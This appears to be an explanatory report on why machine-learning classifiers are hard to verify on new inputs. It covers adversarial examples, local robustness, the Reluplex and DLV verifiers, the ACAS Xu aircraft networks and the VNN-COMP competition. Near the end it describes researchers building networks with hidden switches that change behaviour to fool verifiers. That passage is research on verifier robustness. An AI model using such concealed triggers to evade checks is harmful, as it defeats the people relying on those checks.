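# Why machine learning predictions are hard to verify on new inputs

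## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Machine learning builds a program from examples instead of written rules. Engineers use it where people can recognise a right answer but cannot spell out how they reach it, as in reading handwriting or telling a stop sign from a yield sign. The resulting programs are often very accurate, but proving that one will behave well is much harder than measuring that it usually does. In a 2017 blog post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot argued that this may remain true because a useful guarantee must also hold around inputs that nobody has seen yet.

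### Classifiers, test sets and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A simple example is a classifier that identifies handwritten digits. Its input is a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and its output is one of the ten digits. The most common collection of such pictures is MNIST, in which each picture is labelled with the digit it shows. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on one part of the collection, the training set. The remaining pictures, 10,000 in MNIST, form the test set and are not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test pictures that the trained classifier labels correctly.

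Holding pictures back matters because a program could score perfectly on the training set by memorising it. The chapter *Generalization* in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning compares a student who has memorised old exam answers with one who has learned the patterns behind them. The first student easily scores higher when an exam reuses old questions, but may be unable to answer new ones, while the second does about as well as before. Generalisation means performing well on inputs that training did not use.

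Measuring generalisation requires a distribution, a rule that sets how likely each possible input is. Nobody can write down the distribution of handwritten digits, but a test set serves as a sample from it. The error rate, or risk, of a classifier is the probability that it is wrong on an input from a stated distribution. The generalisation gap is its error rate on new inputs minus its error rate on the training inputs. Most researchers in the field assume that training and later use share one distribution, but this assumption is easily violated. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, point out that a system trained on carefully composed photographs may do well on similar photographs but badly on casual phone pictures.

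A legitimate input is any input that the system is meant to handle and that has a right answer, even if nobody has collected that input. For example, a 7 that someone will write tomorrow is a legitimate input to a digit classifier. The right answer, called the input's true label, depends on facts about the world or on careful human judgement, not on the classifier's output.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make the model err. The 2018 article prints two pictures of a stop sign that look identical to a person, an ordinary photograph and a copy with a small, precise change that makes a particular network classify it as a yield sign. Much of the research concerns small changes, but in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) prefer a wider definition that includes any input an attacker designs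 to cause a mistake. They also ask where the attacker's starting picture comes from. This matters for verification because the defender may not have that picture on file, whether it is a fresh draw from the distribution or one the attacker chose.

### The argument of 2017 and its 2018 version

Goodfellow and Papernot distinguish testing from verification. Testing means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means producing a convincing argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances. If testing finds n inputs on which the system fails, at least n such inputs exist, which is a lower bound on failures. Defending against an attacker requires an upper bound, an assurance that at most n exist, because the attacker can send inputs that the tester never tried. For example, a model may withstand the fast gradient sign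 method, which generates adversarial examples with little computation, but fail against slower methods that search harder.

Goodfellow and Papernot regard testing as sufficient for ordinary applications, where the aim is to measure the error rate. A random sample of inputs estimates that rate well enough, and statistical learning theory provides a formal but loose guarantee. The error rate gives little assurance against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

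Security therefore calls for a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a model for every input in some region. A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches a verdict. The verifiers of 2017, three of which the post cites, all worked on the same kind of property, called local robustness. The user picks a labelled picture, the reference point, and a distance ε. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same output for every input within ε of that picture. These inputs are the neighbourhood, or ε-ball, of the reference point. Distance is usually measured by the max-norm, the largest change to any single pixel, so a max-norm radius of 0.1 allows all 784 pixels to change by up to 0.1 at once.

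A successful proof covers every picture in the ball, including those no tester would have tried. Goodfellow and Papernot see two limits to such proofs. First, nobody can list all the points near which the classifier should be roughly constant, since the list would have to include every future natural input. Second, the ball is a somewhat arbitrary choice. Researchers keep it small because people agree that such tiny changes don't change the correct label, but the real region with one true label is presumably larger, less regular and harder to describe.

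Later measurements support the remark about size. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports the distance between each picture and the nearest picture of a different class in four standard collections. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the closest such pair in the training set is 0.212 apart in max-norm. The balls usually have a radius of 0.031, so they could be three times as wide before two with different labels met. However, the measurement covers only the photographs in the collection and doesn't establish the right answer for the points between them.

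Goodfellow and Papernot conclude from the two limits that verification first needs a definition of the "legal inputs", their term for the inputs a system should classify correctly, and then a technique that guarantees correct predictions on all of them. They expect the need to generalise to make this particularly difficult, and they offer the three verifiers as a sign of that difficulty. They also raise the possibility that "no verification system will ever exist" because no model will ever be fully robust and accurate. They single out the difficulty of generalising to inputs near legitimate ones the model has not seen. In support, they cite the no free lunch theorem, which limits how well any learning algorithm can do on average over all possible datasets.

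This last step conflates two different worries. The first is that every model errs somewhere. If so, the statement "this model is right on all legitimate inputs" is false of every model, and a sound verifier will never prove it. Such a verifier could still exist and be useful by returning the counterexample. The second worry is that the statement might be true of some model but we might be unable to verify it, because nobody can say which inputs it covers or because the computation would take too long. Only the second would be a failure of verification. The post's standard also changes. Its opening definition requires a convincing argument over a broad range of circumstances, and its upper bound requires reasonable confidence that at most n inputs fail. Being right on every legitimate input is a much stricter standard than either, so showing that it is impossible would not rule out meeting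 the weaker ones.

A year later the argument reappeared, more carefully worded, in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society, with the security researcher Patrick McDaniel as a third author. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot again observe that verifiers establish constant output only around specified points. They also give a new reason for distrusting the ball, which is that even if a defender proves that no adversarial example exists within a given max-norm radius, an attacker may find a change that has a large max-norm but leaves the true label alone. They call verifying the system's behaviour near new test points "an even greater challenge". They drop the 2017 sentence about no verification system ever existing and keep the claim that verification is difficult, which is easier to defend. They recommend building more verification tools, in the hope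 that defenders will eventually gain a fundamental advantage.

### Stability and correctness

Let f(x) be the classifier's output on an input x, c(x) the true label, L the set of legitimate inputs, and x₁ to xₙ the reference points. The formulas below give the guarantee that Goodfellow and Papernot want and the one that a verifier of neighbourhoods provides.

| | Correctness on the legitimate inputs | Stability around n reference points |
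|---|---|---|
| Statement | f(x) = c(x) for every x in L | f(x′) = f(xᵢ) for every i from 1 to n and every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε |
| Inputs in its scope | all of L, collected or not | the n balls of radius ε |
| True label c | appears | does not appear |

The right-hand statement would imply the left-hand one if three conditions held for every legitimate input x. First, x lies within ε of some reference point xᵢ, so the proof applies and f(x) = f(xᵢ). Second, the classifier is correct at that reference point, so f(xᵢ) = c(xᵢ). Third, x and xᵢ have the same true label, so c(xᵢ) = c(x). Together, these equalities give f(x) = c(x). The stability proof establishes none of the three conditions. The first is about coverage of the legitimate inputs, and the other two are about true labels.

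Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call the two conditions on labels initial correctness and "truth proximity". They noticed that researchers were using three definitions of a successful adversarial example without always saying which. The definitions compare the model's output f(x′) on an altered input x′ with either its output f(x) on the original input x, the original's true label c(x), or the altered input's true label c(x′). Only a mismatch with c(x′) guarantees that the model has made a mistake. The three definitions agree when both conditions hold, as they plausibly do for imperceptible changes to pictures that the model already classifies correctly. In general they differ, and for one simple family of learning problems Diochnos and colleagues derived significantly different amounts of robustness from them.

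People use the weaker comparisons because they can measure them. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the version with c(x′) is usually impossible to measure, because nobody has labels for the altered points. A verifier can compute f anywhere in the ball, but it also has no access to c.

Stability can therefore hold where correctness fails. A program that answers "3" to every picture is stable in every ball of every radius, but it is wrong on about nine digits in ten. Less extreme cases occur with real networks. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in stability guarantees, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) define a certificate as a radius within which the prediction provably cannot change. If the model is confidently wrong at x, they write, the certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby. Certifying correctness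 would require the true label at the moment of use, and they judge that no current method comes close to that.

Robust accuracy, the field's standard score, is the probability that an input is both correctly classified and stable within ε. Researchers estimate it from a test set, where they can check initial correctness at the reference points against the labels. They still assume truth proximity, which is plausible for small balls. The correctness check also depends on the labels being reliable. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found MNIST pictures that look alike to both people and the network but have different labels.

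The opposite combination, correct but not provably stable, is also common. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. All ten had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 99.5% with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. They then ran a leading verifier on the first 100 test pictures with a max-norm radius of 0.007. The number of pictures it proved stable varied widely across the ten networks, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 29. The verifier had five minutes per picture, so some of the missing proofs may be due to timeouts rather than instability.

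### Which inputs the neighbourhoods reach

New inputs raise the problem of coverage, as verification researchers readily acknowledge. Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who built one of the three verifiers the blog post cites, wrote in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that local robustness concerns individual points in an infinite space and does not necessarily carry over to unchecked points. They regarded the choice of points as an open problem. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes much the same situation. A network's designer would like to know about all relevant balls, but no formal description of them exists, so researchers check the balls around a test set instead, with no guarantee for the rest.

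The obstacle is specification, which means stating formally which inputs count and which outputs are acceptable for them. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with the question "what is a reasonable input to a model recognizing handwritten digits?" The goal was to verify all reasonable inputs, but the paper settled for those within a set distance of test images. A rule precise enough to separate every possible 7 from every possible non-7 would itself be a digit reader, so an engineer who had one would not need to train a classifier.

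Researchers also disagree somewhat about which inputs belong in the set. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will meet in normal operation, and that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on others. Goodfellow and Papernot are concerned with attackers, who deliberately create inputs that normal operation would not produce. A doctored stop sign still has a right answer, so it belongs among the legitimate inputs for a system that faces attackers. Doctored inputs may not belong in the set for a sorting machine in a locked building. The right set depends on how the system will be used, and a verifier cannot determine it.

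Katz and colleagues define a global robustness that applies to a whole domain and needs no reference points. It requires that, whenever two inputs in the domain lie within a distance δ of each other, the network's confidence in each class differs between them by less than a fixed amount. The definition limits changes in confidence because requiring a constant output class around every point would be too strict. In the cube of possible pictures, one could change a 3 into an 8 in tiny steps without the answer ever changing, so the classifier would have to give every picture the same answer. Global robustness removes the list of points, and with it the problem of coverage within the domain, but it is still a form of stability and still doesn't refer to the true label.

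Widening the balls would cover more legitimate inputs, but a larger ball is less likely to have a single true label. On MNIST, there is little room to widen the balls. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured the max-norm distance from each test picture to its nearest neighbour in the test set. The closest pair is 0.33 apart, and most pictures are considerably further from their nearest neighbours. At a radius of 0.5, every ball contains the grey picture with all pixels at 0.5. The balls around a 3 and an 8 therefore overlap, so no classifier can be constant on both and still tell the digits apart.

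### A worked example of volume

How much of the space of possible pictures do the balls fill? Treat each of the 784 pixels as a coordinate between 0 and 1. All possible pictures then form a cube with 784 dimensions and a volume of 1. A max-norm ball of radius 0.1 is a smaller cube inside it, with sides of length 0.2, since each pixel can go up or down by 0.1. Its volume is at most

0.2 × 0.2 × … × 0.2 (784 factors) = 0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸.

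"At most" is needed because a fully black pixel can only get lighter, which halves the ball's side along that pixel's dimension, and digit pictures are mostly black. With one ball around each of the 10,000 test pictures, the total volume is at most 10,000 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴. The closest two centres are 0.33 apart, so the balls do not overlap and no volume is counted twice. A billion times as many pictures would raise the bound only to about 10⁻⁵³⁵.

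The figure measures volume, so it doesn't show that the classifier is unreliable on the inputs it will receive in practice. Volume treats all points of the cube alike, as if each pixel were set at random. Images made that way look like television static, and a digit reader will never receive them in ordinary use. Cordeiro and colleagues stress that the inputs that do arrive occupy a very small part of the cube. Probability depends on which inputs arrive, so a region with a volume of 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ could in principle hold nearly all of it. The same caution applies to a remark near the end of the 2018 article, where Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot are pessimistic because even a fairly short string of bits has more possible values than the universe has atoms. Most of those values may never occur, although an attacker can search among them.

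Counting the real pictures inside the balls is a fairer measure of coverage than volume. Geng and colleagues did this for MNIST and found that neighbourhoods around the training pictures contained 0% of the test pictures, so the poor coverage is not an artefact of measuring volume. Any two pictures of the same digit were well over 0.05 apart in max-norm, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 edition of the field's annual verification competition. A classifier can still be accurate on inputs outside the balls. Le and Cao's ten networks classify more than 99% of the MNIST test pictures correctly, although those pictures lie outside every ball around a training picture at the radii that verifiers handle.

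## The three early verifiers cited as evidence

Goodfellow and Papernot describe the three verifiers they cite as proving only local robustness, but that description fits only the one that dealt with photographs, not the ones for a robot arm and aircraft. They also take the verifiers as a sign that the need to generalise makes full verification hard, which the three papers don't support well either.

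### A robot arm and a range of outputs

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella published the oldest of the three verifiers in 2010. Their network predicts where the hand of an industrial robot arm will be. It takes the angles of the arm's six joints and returns the hand's position along one axis, in metres, so its output is a number and not a class. Pulina and Tacchella trained it on 141 examples from a simulator, and in all of them the hand stayed within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace. They wanted to prove that the network never predicts a position outside that range. In symbols, the property is

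l ≤ ν(x) ≤ h for every x in I,

where ν(x) is the network's output, I is the box of all allowed joint angles, and l and h are limits that the user chooses.

The network has one hidden layer, a row of just three neurons between input and output. Each neuron adds up the six angles with different weights and passes the sum through the logistic function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Constraint solvers can't reason exactly about such curves, so Pulina and Tacchella enclose the curve in a staircase of boxes, each of width p. The curve's slope never exceeds 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 across each box, which allows the boxes to be low. Pulina and Tacchella call the network with boxes in place of curves an abstraction. Its output is an interval containing every value the real network could return, so if that interval is within the limits, the real network's output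 is too.

An input that pushes the abstraction past a limit may not do the same to the real network, because the boxes also contain values that the curve never takes. When the solver finds such an input, the program runs the real network on it. If the real output is also past the limit, the property is false and the search ends. Otherwise the program divides p by 1.1, which makes the staircase finer, and tries again.

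The network did not have the intended property. The program found real violations for limits of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 metres on either side of the centre. The tightest limit it could prove was 0.575 metres, about 64% wider than the one intended. Each of these runs took under seven seconds, but greater precision, set by a smaller p, took much longer. With three hidden neurons and a limit of 0.65 metres, the solver needed 0.13 seconds with p at 0.5, 30 seconds with p at 0.05 and about 27 hours with p at 0.005. A follow-up paper, *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (2012), presented such networks as an outstanding challenge for SMT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once.

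This system proved that the network's output stays within a specified range over the whole box of joint angles. The 2017 post says instead that it showed the output class to be constant across a neighbourhood, but the network has no classes and the proof uses no reference point. An earlier blog post, *Thoughts on "Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks"* (2016), describes the property correctly and calls it "a bit boring".

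The property is also weak. Pulina and Tacchella report one set of joint angles for which the network predicted 0.484 metres and the simulator gave 0.17. That prediction is within the proved limit of 0.575 metres, even though it is off by 31 centimetres.

### Photographs and a search through the layers

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) study image classifiers. They acknowledge that these classifiers lack a formal specification in the usual sense, so they check only local robustness in a small region that the user specifies around one image.

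Such a region contains infinitely many points, so their tool, DLV, searches it in steps. Each step raises or lowers some of the coordinates by a fixed amount. Starting from the image, DLV follows every sequence of steps until it leaves the region, checking for a change of class. The search is exhaustive only if the steps are minimal, meaning that no change of class can go undetected between the two ends of a step.

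DLV can run the same search on the numbers in a hidden layer instead of the pixels. It chooses each layer's region to cover the region in the previous layer, and tries to choose steps fine enough to reproduce the previous layer's steps. If it succeeds, a proof in a deeper layer also holds for the shallower one.

Coarse steps can miss a change of class, as happened with a toy network that classifies a point, given its two coordinates, as above or below a curve with over 99% accuracy. Huang and colleagues had DLV check a grid of nine points in a square extending one unit in each direction from (3.59, 1.11). All nine had the same class, although the class changes inside the square. DLV found a change only when it moved to the first hidden layer, where its steps were equivalent to finer steps in the input.

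The real networks were large for the time. The digit classifier had about 600,000 parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the CIFAR-10 classifier had 1.25 million. A third network classified German traffic signs. The largest, VGG16, had 138 million parameters and sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. On a laptop, DLV took up to several minutes to find an adversarial example for a digit, and between a few seconds and 20 minutes for a CIFAR-10 picture. For VGG16, Huang and colleagues show two photographs of street signs. DLV found an adversarial example for one and labeled the other safe against changes to 20,000 of the 3.2 million coordinates in the second layer, or about 0.6%.

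DLV reaches this scale by searching only a small part of the space. It varies only the coordinates whose values are furthest from the layer's average, and it sorts these into small groups, called features, that it assumes act independently. For the digit classifier, it chose at most 150 of the 21,632 coordinates in the first layer, in groups of five. Varying all 150 together would require about 2¹⁵⁰ (roughly 10⁴⁵) combinations, while treating them as thirty independent groups requires only about 30 × 2⁵ = 960.

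Goodfellow and Papernot point out that the search can miss an adversarial example that breaks these assumptions. Huang and colleagues concede that it is impractical to check whether the steps are minimal in a large network. They add that the computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of features, making it impractical for larger images.

### Case splitting with two neurons

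*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided both the staircase and the grid by handling only one kind of neuron, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It is called active in the first case and inactive in the second. In each case its output is a linear function of its input, which a solver can treat exactly.

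The running example in *Reluplex* has equations equivalent to the following. The network has one input x and two hidden neurons a and b, and its output y is their sum:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 1. The quickest method is to bound each neuron separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is true but too loose to prove the property, because it includes the case where a and b both equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

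Case splitting keeps track of that conflict. Each neuron is either active or inactive, which gives four cases:

| Neuron a | Neuron b | Values of x that fit | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| active | active | only 0 | x − x = 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows together cover every x from −1 to 1, and y is at most 1 in each, so the property holds. The network computes the absolute value of x.

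With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, because each neuron can be active or inactive. Ten neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A solver can often avoid most of them. In the example, if a is active, then x is at least 0. Then −x is at most 0, so b must be 0 and the solver doesn't need to split on b.

Reluplex builds on this saving. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to search for an input that violates the property. It begins with trial values for all neurons, even if these break some of the constraints, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only after five repairs to that neuron have failed to settle it. It also tightens the bounds on every neuron as it runs, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was enough to settle the others. If the repairs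 succeed, the result is a counterexample. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete, so no trick of this kind is likely to work every time. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in all cases, although a proposed answer is easy to check, in this case by running the network on the proposed input.

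To show that finding the input is hard, they translate a standard NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses. Each clause has three entries, and each entry is a yes-or-no variable or its opposite. The question is whether some choice of the variables makes at least one entry true in every clause. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU can check a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

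1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

The result for each clause equals 1 if any entry is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses in a puzzle, and the total reaches n exactly when the values chosen for the variables solve it. Some extra neurons keep each input close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

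The puzzle determines the weights of these networks, so there is no training, and the proof doesn't involve data, a distribution or unseen inputs. The proof also concerns the worst case, and networks that people use in practice may be easier to verify.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's developers had first used a lookup table that maps sensor readings to advice. The table took up over two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory limits in certified aircraft hardware, so they trained networks to reproduce it in under three megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on tests, including 1.5 million simulated encounters.

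Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to a network: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, its heading relative to one's own, and the two speeds. The other two, the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine values), determine which of 45 networks to use. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

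Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems involving two of these networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

They then used Reluplex to check ten properties that matter for flying. The times below are totals over all the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

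| | Required behaviour | Inputs covered | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Intruder over 55,947 feet away and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, timeout for 4 | 110 |
| 2 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | As in 1 | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Never "clear of conflict" | Intruder straight ahead at 1,500 to 1,800 feet, approaching | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 |
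| 4 | Never "clear of conflict" | Intruder straight ahead at 1,500 to 1,800 feet, moving away but slower | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 |
| 5 | "Strong right" | Intruder at 250 to 400 feet, approaching from the left | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 |
| 6 | "Clear of conflict" | Intruder at 12,000 feet or more, off to the side or behind, on a nearly opposite heading | Proved for 1 network | 50 |
| 7 | Never a strong turn | All inputs, for a network used when vertical separation is large | Timeout | – |
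| 8 | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Intruder behind on a similar heading, both aircraft fast, previous advice "weak left" | False for 1 network | 11 |
| 9 | "Strong left" | Intruder at 2,000 to 7,000 feet, both aircraft slow, previous advice "weak right" | Proved for 1 network | 28 |
| 10 | "Clear of conflict" | Intruder at 36,000 feet or more, on a nearly opposite heading, both aircraft fast | Proved for 1 network | 5.5 |

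Reluplex tried to verify 171 pairings of a property with a network. It proved the property in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The proofs and refutations took about ten days of computing in total.

Katz and colleagues tested local robustness separately, on one network at five arbitrarily chosen points, using five distances from 0.01 to 0.1. At three of the points, the advice was provably constant at every distance. At the other two, it was constant up to 0.025, but Reluplex found an input that changed it at 0.05. Larger neighbourhoods took far longer to check. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds at a distance of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. Global robustness was feasible to prove only for small networks.

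### Regions without a reference point

Local robustness was a side experiment in *Reluplex*. The description in the 2017 post doesn't fit the paper's ten main properties, which have no reference point. They cover whole regions of a five-number input space, defined by limits on distance, angle and speed, and apply to every encounter in those regions, whether or not it appeared in the training data.

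These properties also concern whether the answer is right, unlike local robustness. Property 5 specifies the advice the network should give when an intruder closes in from the left, and a network that consistently advised anything else would fail it.

The proved properties still fall well short of full correctness. Properties 3 and 4 rule out one piece of advice and leave the other four open, and property 1 only limits a score. Four others do specify the advice, but each applies to only one of the 45 networks. The regions they cover are also small. Property 7 is the only one that covers the whole input space, and Reluplex timed out on it. The largest region with a successful proof, for property 6, covers about 80% of the range of distances, 78% of the angles and all speeds, but the intruder's heading may vary by only 0.005 radians, about 0.3 degrees, out of a full circle. That is 0.80 × 0.78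 × 0.0008, or about 0.05% of the space by volume. Volume is a poor guide to how often such encounters occur, but most of the space clearly has no proof.

A list of properties can also be wrong. Property 2 looked reasonable but failed for 35 of the 36 networks. Katz and colleagues then learned that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Only people who understood the system could tell that the specification was at fault.

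The counterexample to property 8 was an encounter in which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They could identify the disagreement because the table supplies an answer even for encounters that no one has labelled by hand. Image classifiers have nothing comparable. With a table, one can at least state the requirement that the network give the right advice everywhere, by treating the table's advice as the true label.

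The table is an imperfect standard, however. It lists separate points, so someone has to decide what the right advice is between them, and Katz and colleagues note that the smoother networks sometimes do better than the table. Its entries come from a calculation that uses a model of how aircraft behave and weighs the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. Even perfect agreement with the table would not prove that aircraft following the advice stay apart. Katz and colleagues leave that question to future work, in which they hope to combine their method with one that analyses the flight paths. A later case in this report goes further and uses a model of the world to define the legitimate inputs themselves.

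### What the papers say about generalisation

All three papers run into limits, but mostly of other kinds. Computation limited all of them. A solver could take 27 hours on three neurons, DLV had to skip most of each layer, and Reluplex timed out on the one property that covered the whole input space. Huang and colleagues also lacked a formal specification of what a picture shows, and Katz and colleagues ran into a specification problem with property 2.

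Only Pulina and Tacchella measure generalisation. They trained the robot-arm network on 140 of the 141 examples, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every example. The typical error on the left-out example was 0.024 metres, which they say users of such networks would consider very satisfactory. Yet their verifier found joint angles for which the network's prediction was more than 0.55 metres from the centre, far outside the range of the training data. The network did well on average over new inputs but badly on a few, which the verifier found. Poor generalisation made the property false, but the verifier still reached a verdict.

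Huang and colleagues note that classifiers are usually measured by their error rate, but say they are interested in individual decisions instead. Katz and colleagues mention generalisation as a reason to want proofs, but they don't measure it.

On a more charitable reading of the citation, Goodfellow and Papernot may have meant that these researchers checked small neighbourhoods because nobody can list all the inputs a system will meet. This is a fair description of the work on photographs. But the robot arm takes six angles and the aircraft networks take five physical quantities, and anyone can write down the range of each. A proof over these ranges covers every future input within them, so unseen inputs pose no special difficulty. These two cases differ from the photographs because their legitimate inputs are easier to describe. The papers therefore support the post's remarks about neighbourhoods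 for images, but they give little reason to think that generalisation is what makes verification hard.

### How far verifiers have come

The computational limits on verifiers have eased considerably since 2017. Researchers compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in July 2026, which ranked 13 tools on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

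The 45 aircraft networks are still among the benchmarks, with ten properties and 186 problems. The time limits for these problems add up to six hours, while Reluplex needed ten days for a slightly smaller set in 2017. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* now teaches users of the company's software to verify the aircraft networks.

These networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are now among the smaller ones in the competition. VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, is also a benchmark. DLV could examine only a fraction of one of its layers. Another network takes 1.2 million inputs. The competition also includes vision transformers, a more recent design for image networks, although those in the dedicated benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, because how hard a proof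 is also depends on the property and on how many neurons can switch between active and inactive within the region. The organisers allow an average of about 20 minutes for each VGG16 problem, and they still call neural network verification an open problem.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines the two methods from the two-neuron example. It first bounds every neuron with straight lines above and below instead of fixed numbers. This takes little computation and preserves some of the connection between neurons that simple intervals lose. It then splits neurons into cases only where those bounds are too loose. Both steps run on graphics processors, which handle many cases at once. The second-place tool, vibecheck, uses similar methods, and a team at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write it over two months.

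Verification is still NP-complete even with faster tools, so some networks will always be slow to verify unless someone finds a fast algorithm for all NP-complete problems. But a network that took days to check in 2017 may take minutes now, and the time does not depend on the number of training examples or unseen inputs.

### Rounding errors

Rounding is a separate problem, because proofs usually describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while computers round. Rounding can also affect the verifier itself. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of the simplex method and recalculated when it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

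A verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly can still be wrong about the network in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, trace this to the order of operations. In exact arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 1 in any order. A computer that uses the common double-precision format and rounds down gets 1 if it subtracts first, but 0 if it adds the 1 first, because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and the order may depend on the hardware and software or vary from one run to the next.

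Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the idealised network and unsound for the network as it runs. They also built networks with a hidden switch that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and changes the network's behaviour. Every verifier they tested was fooled by at least some of them. Because these networks were deliberately malicious, the experiment shows what an attacker could do but gives little evidence of how often an honestly trained network would differ from its idealised version in a way that matters. The fault could appear on a training image as easily as on a new one. One possible remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known bound.

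The organisers of VNN-COMP face a milder form of the problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to meet its limits exactly and ran the network in one fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on such borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

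### A limit from logic

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan writes an input, the system's output and a policy as one string x, and lets P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan's theorem is that, for any sound proof system whose proofs a program can list, and for every sufficiently large n, no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n" has a proof in that system.

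Suppose that, for arbitrarily large n, there were proofs that a specific string x has complexity greater than n. A program could go through all proofs in turn, stop at the first one that establishes this for a given n, and print the x in it. The program needs to contain little more than the rules of proof and the number n, which takes only about log n digits to write down. For large n the program is therefore much shorter than n, which contradicts the proof that the string it prints has complexity greater than n.

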